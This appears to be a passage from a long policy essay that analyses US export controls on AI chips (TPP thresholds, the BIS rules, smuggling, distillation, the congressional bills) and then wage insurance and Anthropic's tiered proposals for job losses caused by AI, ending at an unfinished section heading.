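Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. Almost all of that memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. To print the finest circuits, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it has never shipped one to China. A handful of friendly governments can therefore control the supply if they agree to do so.

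Training also takes chips in bulk. The number required is

N = C / (s × u × t)

where C is the training compute, s is the chip's top speed, u is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and t is the training time. Take a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold, on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of top speed, finishing in 90 days would take about 320,000 chips. Mounted in servers, they would weigh more than 5,000 tonnes and draw roughly 450 megawatts, as much as a small city. A copy of the finished model would fit on a few hard drives.

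### From threshold to enforcement

Officials first need a way to tell which chips to control. The American rule uses Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip about the same score at either length. The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368.

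| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

A seller could try to get under the threshold by replacing one big chip with several small ones. The rule therefore also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter is high enough. A lighter tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400 for less dense chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below that, with a TPP of 2,368.

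If a chip is over the threshold, the exporter must apply for a license from BIS, the Commerce Department's export office. Whether BIS grants it depends mostly on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS almost always refuses, whereas under "case-by-case" review it may approve the sale with conditions.

The exporter also has to find out who will use the chips. A Malaysian company founded three months ago that orders 4,000 servers should raise suspicion. American officials can visit a buyer to check whether the servers are there, but the buyer can pass the inspection and resell the chips the following week.

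Violators face fines and up to 20 years in prison. Few get caught, partly because BIS is underfunded, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), a Georgetown University researcher's testimony to a congressional commission. Lohn argues that stopping even a small fraction of the billions of dollars in illegal shipments would justify a larger budget.

### The rules since October 2022

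The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia offered China the A800, almost the same chip with slower connections. BIS responded a year later, in October 2023, with a revision that replaced the connection test with the density test. From November, the revision also required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the revised rule.

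In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have had easy access, while most other countries would have been limited to 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

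The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied. As late as May 31, 2026, BIS had to remind exporters that selling to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a license, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.

US policy on sales to China itself changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000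 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, which include the H200 but not Blackwell chips.

The conditions were fairly strict. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and exporters had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity from American orders. According to Lohn's testimony on April 30, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had told the Senate a week earlier that China had not bought any of the chips. Beijing apparently preferred a shortage to depending on an American supplier.

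The November 2026 rule deals with rented chips. A Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them from a data center in Malaysia, and BIS had long advised that using a computer remotely is not an export. The new rule largely avoids this problem by controlling the chips themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centers already doing so have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

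Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 758 H100s. At 40 percent of top speed, that many chips would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese developer could not rent enough in one place to train a frontier model quickly. It could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, which would work well for answering customers' questions but poorly for training, because chips have to exchange data constantly during training.

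The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick found these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule finally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

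### MATCH, OVERWATCH and the defense bill

Everything in that history came from the executive branch, which can reverse it. Congress is now close to writing some of the controls into law. In July, lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, agreed on December 3, and the final text came out five days later.

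The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that the H200 is a generation older and Washington still allows its sale case by case. BIS already presumes it will deny licenses for Blackwell chips, so the bill would mainly stop an administration from reversing that policy, as the current one did with the H20 and H200. The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, somewhat like its power to review foreign arms sales.

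The MATCH Act deals with the machines that make chips. American rules do little good if a Chinese factory can buy an equivalent machine from Japan or the Netherlands, so the act would push allies to restrict more of their own sales. Washington has leverage because it claims authority over the American parts and technology that most foreign machines contain. The version in the defense bill is softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that foreign makers can now sell to China, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

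A third measure would require businesses to keep track of their chips. One method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a round trip of 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 38 milliseconds, no matter how its owner tampered with the connection. Owners could still disconnect a chip or try to extract its secret key. Lohn thinks a system of this kind is probably worth the burden because the chips are so valuable.

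McGuire adds that the bill would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which would give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

As of December 8, the House had not voted on the final text, though it could do so within days. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it attractive to attach measures that might stall on their own. The chip measures could become law within about five months of entering the defense bill debate, much faster than California passed its frontier AI law. No bill on testing or blocking frontier models has come as close to becoming law.

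Support also grew after press reports of a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to America's lead but does not estimate how much of it they explain. The lead in computing power is easier to see. Pilz and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers they could identify in March 2025, and China had 15 percent. Their list covered only a fraction of the world's total, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide what they own.

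The gap between models is smaller than this suggests. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders. If compute for frontier training runs grows fourfold a year, which was roughly the trend into 2025, a country with one-fifth as much compute should be about 14 months behind:

log 5 / log 4 ≈ 1.16 years

This calculation is crude. A country with less computing power can put a larger share of it into one model, and Chinese developers also read American research, smuggle chips, rent them abroad and train on American models' answers. Any of these could account for the missing eight months.

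Export controls do not account for the whole gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies, since American companies also have more money to spend. The best evidence that the controls hurt is probably a 2024 interview with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had no reason to flatter the US government. He said his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

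Computing power matters after training too, because every answer a model gives takes some of it. A country with a good model but few chips can run fewer copies, which leaves it less AI labor for companies, cyberattacks or AI research. If AI systems do more of the research, a shortage of chips will probably slow progress more than it did when people did nearly all of it. Comparing each country's best model would not show these effects.

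Domestic production has not filled the gap. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, planned to produce about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has about four-fifths of an H100's TPP, so the total would equal about 480,000 H100s. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), McGuire projected that Huawei's output would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. His reasons are sound, since Huawei's suppliers lack the best lithography machines and enough high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia's chips keep improving. He does want the controls to stay, however, and a breakthrough in manufacturing could prove his projection wrong.

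### Smuggled chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips, and noted that one of its newest systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On December 3, 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling the chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). At 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and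 cooling, that is about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. Many of these servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers.

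The public figures support only part of the estimate. They show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Huang has said that a one-gigawatt data center contains about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. At that rate, $11 billion would equip about a third of a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years or from routes that the statistics miss, such as re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. To accept that part of the estimate, readers have to trust data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

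If the total is even half right, smuggling has given China about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's planned production. In that case, better enforcement could slow Chinese developers more than a lower performance threshold would. However, smuggled chips are expensive, come without the manufacturer's support, and are often scattered among buyers who could not easily combine them for one large training run.

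The November rule has already disrupted chip rentals. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since then, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese developers to respond by training models at home and running them abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may also legally build a data center in the United States and use it from China, because the chips never leave the United States.

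### Distillation

A developer short of chips can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competing products.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The copier gets those answers for the price of a subscription, without paying for the research and computing power behind them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese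 AI firms* (2026).

An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

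A rough calculation supports the second view. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. A company that copies answers therefore still needs its own capable model to start with, and the chips to train it. But 32 billion tokens of expert reasoning can be much more useful than the same amount of ordinary web text, particularly for teaching a model to write software or solve multi-step problems. Distillation could save a developer a lot of expensive late-stage training, but not the earlier training.

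Distillation also works better for catching up than for overtaking. A model trained mainly to imitate another gains little from further imitation once the two are equally good. So distillation can help explain why the lag is only six months, but it would not by itself bring the lag to zero.

Chip controls barely affect distillation, because querying a model takes hardly any chips. The developer being copied has to spot the suspicious accounts, which is hard when resellers spread the requests among thousands of customers. Lohn finds it uncertain whether distillation violates American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which senators introduced in April, would make it more clearly illegal, but he doubts that the penalties are strong enough. A court order against a company in Hangzhou would also be hard to enforce.

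### The case against the controls

Nvidia, the best-known opponent of the controls, reported a $4.5 billion charge in May 2025, mostly for H20 chips it could no longer sell. Huang called the controls a failure that month and later said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He has valued that market at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia argues that the lost revenue would have paid for research that keeps American chips ahead.

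The argument that export controls hurt Nvidia's sales is less convincing because, for most of the AI boom, Nvidia has sold nearly everything TSMC could make for it. A chip that isn't sold in China is usually sold in the United States instead. China also caused some of the lost sales itself by declining to buy the H200 when it could.

A more serious objection is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and others a base of developers that subsidies never could. Chinese developers used to have little reason to use Huawei's weaker chips and software. Now they have to, and each one that rewrites its programs for Huawei makes the chips more useful to the next. Nvidia's software, CUDA, became dominant in a similar way. Huawei could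 eventually sell its chips abroad too, and Washington would lose its leverage.

Supporters reply that China was determined to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and started a large state investment fund for it in 2014. They also question whether Huawei is held back by a lack of customers. If it is, selling Nvidia chips to China would take business from Huawei and slow its progress. But if Huawei is short of good machines and memory, it will sell all it can make either way, and every Nvidia chip adds to China's total. McGuire's figures suggest that production is the limit for now, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that it would protect Huawei's market in any case. This favors restricting both chips and equipment, though that could change in a few years if Chinese factories solve their production problems.

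Critics also say that scarcity has made Chinese engineers more inventive. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 used 2,048 H800 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million, which was low enough to surprise many in the industry. But DeepSeek published most of its methods, and American developers could apply them to much larger numbers of chips. More efficient methods therefore reduce the effect of a shortage, but having more chips is still an advantage.

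The controls can also provoke retaliation. After the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China announced broad licensing requirements for rare earths, which are used in motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. Both governments suspended their measures within weeks. Because China refines most of the world's rare earths, American officials have to consider what it might withhold before they tighten the rules.

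### Whether chip controls can keep pace

Chip controls have a large advantage over laws about models because they work before anyone knows what a model can do. An evaluator needs a finished or nearly finished model to test, and a company usually takes well over a year to order chips, install them and train a model on them. A government that restricts the chips doesn't need to predict whether the resulting model would be better at biology or at hacking.

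Officials can also change the rules faster than a legislature can. BIS released the text of its November rule on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. Johnson reports that BIS used its authority under the 2018 export control act to skip the usual advance notice and comment. It is collecting comments until January.

Quick rulemaking makes it just as easy to relax a control as to impose one. The administration blocked sales of the H20 and allowed them again within three months, and the January rule opened the Chinese market to a much better chip without a vote in Congress. The OVERWATCH Act would make the controls more stable but somewhat less flexible. By the time its ban expired, Nvidia's best chip would probably be a generation or two beyond Blackwell.

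The effect of a fixed performance limit changes as chips improve. The TPP limit of 4,800 was just below the score of Nvidia's best widely used chip in 2022, and the B200 now exceeds it more than sevenfold. The limit has become stricter, in that the chips China may buy are further behind the best ones. But it also becomes less relevant once China can make better chips than the ones it may buy. Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, so withholding an American chip that scores 5,000 now does little except limit how many chips China has.

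TPP may also measure the wrong thing. To write each token, a model has to read its active parameters from memory, so when it serves one user at a time, its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

For a model with 70 gigabytes of active parameters, an H100 could produce at most about 48 tokens a second (3,350 / 70), and an H20 about 57 (4,000 / 70). The H20 is slightly faster at this task even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. In 2023, developers used most of their computing power to train models on text, so this speed mattered much less than it does now that models write long chains of reasoning, both for customers and during their own training. BIS added a bandwidth limit to its licensing policy in January 2026, more than two years after Nvidia designed the H20.

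## Wage insurance and other responses to job loss

If chip controls work as Amodei hopes, the United States will have more AI labor than any rival, and American workers will be among the first to compete with it. Amodei thinks AI could displace more people than earlier technologies did, and for longer, because it may be a general substitute for human thinking and is changing the economy faster. He wants governments to slow job losses and support the people affected while society works out what people will do if machines can do most jobs. Anthropic (2026) released an *Economic Policy Framework* with his essay in June, and said it was meant to give workers, companies and governments time to adapt.

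Job policy may also affect whether voters accept the rest of the program. Amodei sees public hostility to data centers as largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety. If he is right, a government that does little about lost jobs will find it harder to build the computing capacity it considers strategic. The United States made a similar bargain from 1962 to 2022, when Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, partly to maintain support for freer trade.

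### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance is a temporary payment to a displaced worker who takes a lower-paid job. It makes up part of the difference between the old wage and the new one:

payment = replacement rate × (old wage − new wage)

Programs usually cap the total payout and stop paying after a set time. Unlike unemployment benefits, which stop when someone finds a job, wage insurance pays only people who are working again, so it rewards taking a job. There is no real private market for it, probably in part because the people most eager to buy a policy would be those who expected to lose their jobs.

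TAA included a program of this kind for workers aged 50 and over. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)*, it paid half the difference between the old and new wages until the worker had received $10,000 or two years had passed, and it excluded anyone who earned more than $50,000 a year in the new job. A machinist whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 a year would have received $625 a month and reached the $10,000 cap after 16 months.

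These terms would do very little for a programmer who used to earn $150,000. If she takes a job at $90,000, she is over the earnings limit and gets nothing. If she takes one at $50,000, the program pays half the difference, or $50,000 a year, so she reaches the $10,000 cap in about ten weeks. Over two years she gets back 5 percent of the $200,000 she loses in wages. Congress first set the two limits in 2002, and prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since then. Doubling both limits would make her eligible in the $90,000 job, but she would get only $20,000 toward the $120,000 she would lose over two years.

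Amodei's essay describes something much more generous. In a footnote, he explains that wage insurance pays people the difference between their old and new salaries, which implies a replacement rate of 100 percent. The worker's total income while the payments last is

total income = (1 − r) × new wage + r × old wage

where r is the replacement rate. At r = 0.5, a worker keeps 50 cents of each additional dollar of pay. At r = 1, total income always equals the old wage, so a job at $45,000 is worth exactly as much as one at $55,000. The worker has no financial reason to look for the better-paid job, and an employer who knows this can offer less. Full replacement would make it painless to start at the bottom of a new career, which is Amodei's purpose, but the programmer in the $50,000 job would cost the government $100,000 a year. Anthropic's framework recommends payments with a cap and a time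 limit, so the footnote may just be loosely worded.

Wage insurance is also poorly suited to slowing displacement, because it starts after the worker has lost the job and gives the employer no reason to delay a layoff. It may, however, shorten the time people spend out of work.

### Evidence from three countries

The best evidence that it does so comes from the American program. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with those just under. People of 49 and 51 are much alike, but only the older group clearly qualified, so a jump in employment at 50 is probably an effect of the program.

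Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues measured the change at 50 among workers whose firms had applied unsuccessfully for TAA, and subtracted it.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over the four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the payments themselves. That is about a quarter more than the $68,630 average for workers who just missed the cutoff. The gain came mainly from returning to work sooner, as eligible workers spent almost four months less out of work over the period. There was no sign that they settled for lower wages.

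Workers just under 50 could still get TAA's extended unemployment benefits, but only while they took part in training. Wage insurance might therefore have had an advantage partly because it let people skip a program that kept others out of work. Hyman and colleagues checked this with a model of job search, and their result did not seem to depend on how generous the alternative was. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia workers, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects.

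The program also appears to have paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. A 20 percent tax on the extra $18,000, for example, would raise $3,600 per eligible worker. The average recipient claimed about $5,600, but the program cost less than that per eligible worker because those who stayed unemployed or found jobs that paid as well as their old ones claimed nothing.

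Trials in other countries were less encouraging. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project randomly selected displaced workers in five cities and offered them 75 percent of their lost earnings for two years. The effects were modest, and few people used the offer. To receive the money, workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the evaluators concluded that many could not find a suitable one in time.

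Germany offered wage insurance to displaced workers aged 50 and over, paying half the difference between their old and new wages in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Workers had to apply before starting the new job, and few applied. When researchers told a group of workers about the program, awareness rose but participation rose only slightly, so the estimates of its effect on employment are too noisy to be useful. Other German evaluations found minimal effects.

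These rules probably explain much of the difference in results. The American program had a 26-week deadline during its pilot, and few workers received payments until Congress dropped the deadline in 2009. A related Canadian program, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave people a year to find full-time work, and its effects were similar to the later American ones. Still, this explanation is partly a guess made after the results were known. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project was a randomized trial, which is normally a stronger design than an age cutoff, though its sample may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

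### When a whole occupation shrinks

A trade shock typically closes particular factories, so a bookkeeper who loses her job at a furniture plant can keep the books at a hospital. If AI takes over bookkeeping everywhere, she has to compete with other bookkeepers for jobs where her experience is worth much less.

Some American findings are reassuring on this point. The program covered many industries, including services, and Hyman and colleagues found no sign that it worked worse where unemployment was high. Most workers in their sample changed industries, but eligible workers were no more likely to do so than ineligible ones. Supporters of wage insurance had hoped it would move people out of declining industries. The study also provides little evidence about workers aged 30, who have more time to build a second career.

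Scale is a bigger problem. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the American program, too few to affect the labor market as a whole. If 100 displaced bookkeepers compete for 60 jobs, wage insurance for one of them improves her chances, but covering all of them may mostly change who gets the jobs, unless employers respond to the larger supply of willing applicants by creating more.

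In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues varied the share of young, educated job seekers who got intensive help finding work across many French areas. Those who got help did better at first, but partly at the expense of those who did not, especially where jobs were scarce. A large program for workers who lose jobs to AI could have the same problem, and then it would no longer pay for itself.

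A two-year payment also cannot replace a permanent loss. The machinist who drops from $60,000 to $45,000 at age 50 and works until 65 loses $225,000 if his pay never recovers. The old program would have covered about 4 percent of that. Wage insurance is better suited to people who need temporary support while they move to a new career than to people whose skills have permanently lost their value.

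### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic does not claim to know how bad job displacement will be. It sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate and lists wage insurance among the measures to adopt now.

| Unemployment | Main proposal | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: about 5%, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Investment accounts for all Americans | Wage insurance, tax credits for retaining workers, training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching |
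| Tier 2: about 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically | Help for hard-hit industries, payments for basic needs, rules and incentives that slow displacement |
| Tier 3: above historical peaks | Long-term income support | Larger and longer wage insurance, new taxes, more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching, possibly basic income or public stakes in AI companies |

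In the second tier, Anthropic would support regulating how fast companies replace their workers. It wants the same rules for every company, since a company that held back alone would lose business to its competitors. Amodei makes a similar argument about slowing the development of frontier models.

Anthropic also warns that some early measures could later do harm. Wage insurance and retention credits tie support to having a job, which makes sense if the labor market will recover. If demand for human work falls permanently, a government might want to loosen the link between jobs and income instead. Anthropic therefore expects some tools from the first two tiers to be phased out if conditions approach the third.

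The third tier refers to "historical peaks" in unemployment without giving a number. The highest monthly rate since the current series began in 1948 was 14.8 percent, in April 2020, but estimates for 1933 are about 25 percent. A government could reasonably use either figure, and the difference between them is more than 15 million people out of work.

### The unemployment rate as a trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as its primary trigger because people understand it and the government measures it regularly. The rate was 4.3 percent when the framework came out (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*), so only the first tier would have applied.

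The unemployment rate can lag behind a recession. In the recession that began in December 2007, it did not pass 8.5 percent until March 2009, 15 months later. It peaked at 10 percent in October 2009, four months after the recession had ended. A strict 10 percent trigger would have started the second tier's measures after most of the damage was done. In 2020 the rate rose from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in a month, and the delay came instead from the states' computer systems, some of which took months to pay out emergency benefits.

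The rate also leaves out a lot of people. It is the number of people looking for work divided by everyone who is either working or looking:

unemployment rate = unemployed / (employed + unemployed)

In a town with 950 people working and 50 looking for work, the unemployment rate is 5 percent. Suppose AI displaces 40 of the workers. Twenty of them give up on finding work, and the other 20 take jobs at half their former pay. Now 930 people are working and 50 are still looking, so the unemployment rate used as the trigger rises only to 5.1 percent, even though 40 people are much worse off.

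For these reasons, Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes the unemployment rate as a delayed, minimum estimate of how many people are affected, and suggests that hiring and labor force participation may be better measures. Anthropic does want governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for any of them, so officials would have to decide when falling wages justified moving to the next tier.

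Wage insurance makes this problem worse. If it works, people move quickly from unemployment into lower-paid jobs, which keeps the unemployment rate down while wages fall. The success of wage insurance, a first-tier measure, could then delay the second tier. A trigger that combined unemployment with, say, the median pay of people who had recently changed jobs would be harder to explain but would detect the fall in wages.

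A trigger based on unemployment also doesn't distinguish job losses caused by AI from others. That hardly matters for unemployment insurance, because someone who has lost a job in an ordinary recession needs the money just as much, but it matters more for taxes. A House bill by Representative Greg Casar would tax AI at rates of 2 and 3 percent when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and raise the rates as unemployment increases, according to Fortune (2026). An oil shock that increased unemployment could therefore raise taxes on AI companies that had not displaced any workers.

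### What AI has done to jobs so far

The triggers would not have been needed yet. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that AI had not caused widespread unemployment. The economist Liya Palagashvili told senators that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss" (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*).

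The clearest warning signs of job loss from AI are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records to study occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. Some of the drop may have another cause, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The study controlled for shocks to individual firms, which accounts for part of this effect but probably not all of it.

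Wage insurance would not help most of these young people, because a graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure.

Other studies find little or no effect. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent on earnings or hours. But their data ended in 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few could hand it a whole day's work.

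A recent study found that heavy users of AI increased their headcount by 10 to 12 percent relative to similar firms that adopted AI more slowly, Windfall Trust reports. Early-career jobs grew too. The study was by Ramp, which sells expense-management software, and the data company Revelio Labs. The firms may have taken business from competitors, in which case total employment need not have risen. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard replied that growing firms may spend more on AI along with everything else.

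Employers expect bigger changes. In surveys this year, 55 percent of business leaders and 68 percent of investors predicted less entry-level hiring, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Companies' statements about layoffs are weaker evidence. Meta said it was shifting toward AI when it laid off 8,000 people in May, but critics suspect that some technology companies cite AI to hide earlier over-hiring.

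The speed of displacement may matter more than the total. Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9 percent of American workers, or about 15 million people, over ten years. The number unemployed at any time is roughly the number who lose jobs each year multiplied by the years each spends looking for another. If 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year and take six months to find new ones, AI raises unemployment by 750,000 people, or about 0.4 percentage points, which would hardly show up in the statistics. If the same 15 million lose their jobs within two years and each takes a year to find work, unemployment rises by 7.5 million, or about 4.4 points, which would be a severe recession.

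### Retention credits, longer benefits, accounts and basic income

Of the alternatives, tax credits for companies that retain and retrain workers come closest to Amodei's goal of slowing job loss, because they take effect before a layoff. But the government also pays companies to keep people they would have kept anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. The credits also favor people who already have jobs over graduates looking for one.

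Unlike wage insurance, longer unemployment insurance helps people who can't find any job. Anthropic cites research from the Great Recession and the pandemic that found it did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the usual objection. States already have offices that pay these benefits, although many of those offices need better computers.

The investment accounts in the first tier would give people a share in the growth AI brings, but the money would grow slowly. At 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,225 after three years. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term.

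Basic income would reach everyone, including graduates and people who had stopped looking for work. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Funding it would require the very rapid economic growth Amodei expects and a way to tax that growth, so Anthropic treats basic income as a possibility for the third tier and does not yet advocate it.

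Some critics oppose all of these measures. Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, argue that earlier programs to ease such transitions did little for workers and raised costs for everyone else, and that similar programs could now leave millions idle. Government retraining does have a mixed record. But wage insurance pays only people who are working, so the objection about idleness does not apply to it, and the American results contradict the claim that no such program has helped.

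### Who would qualify and who would pay

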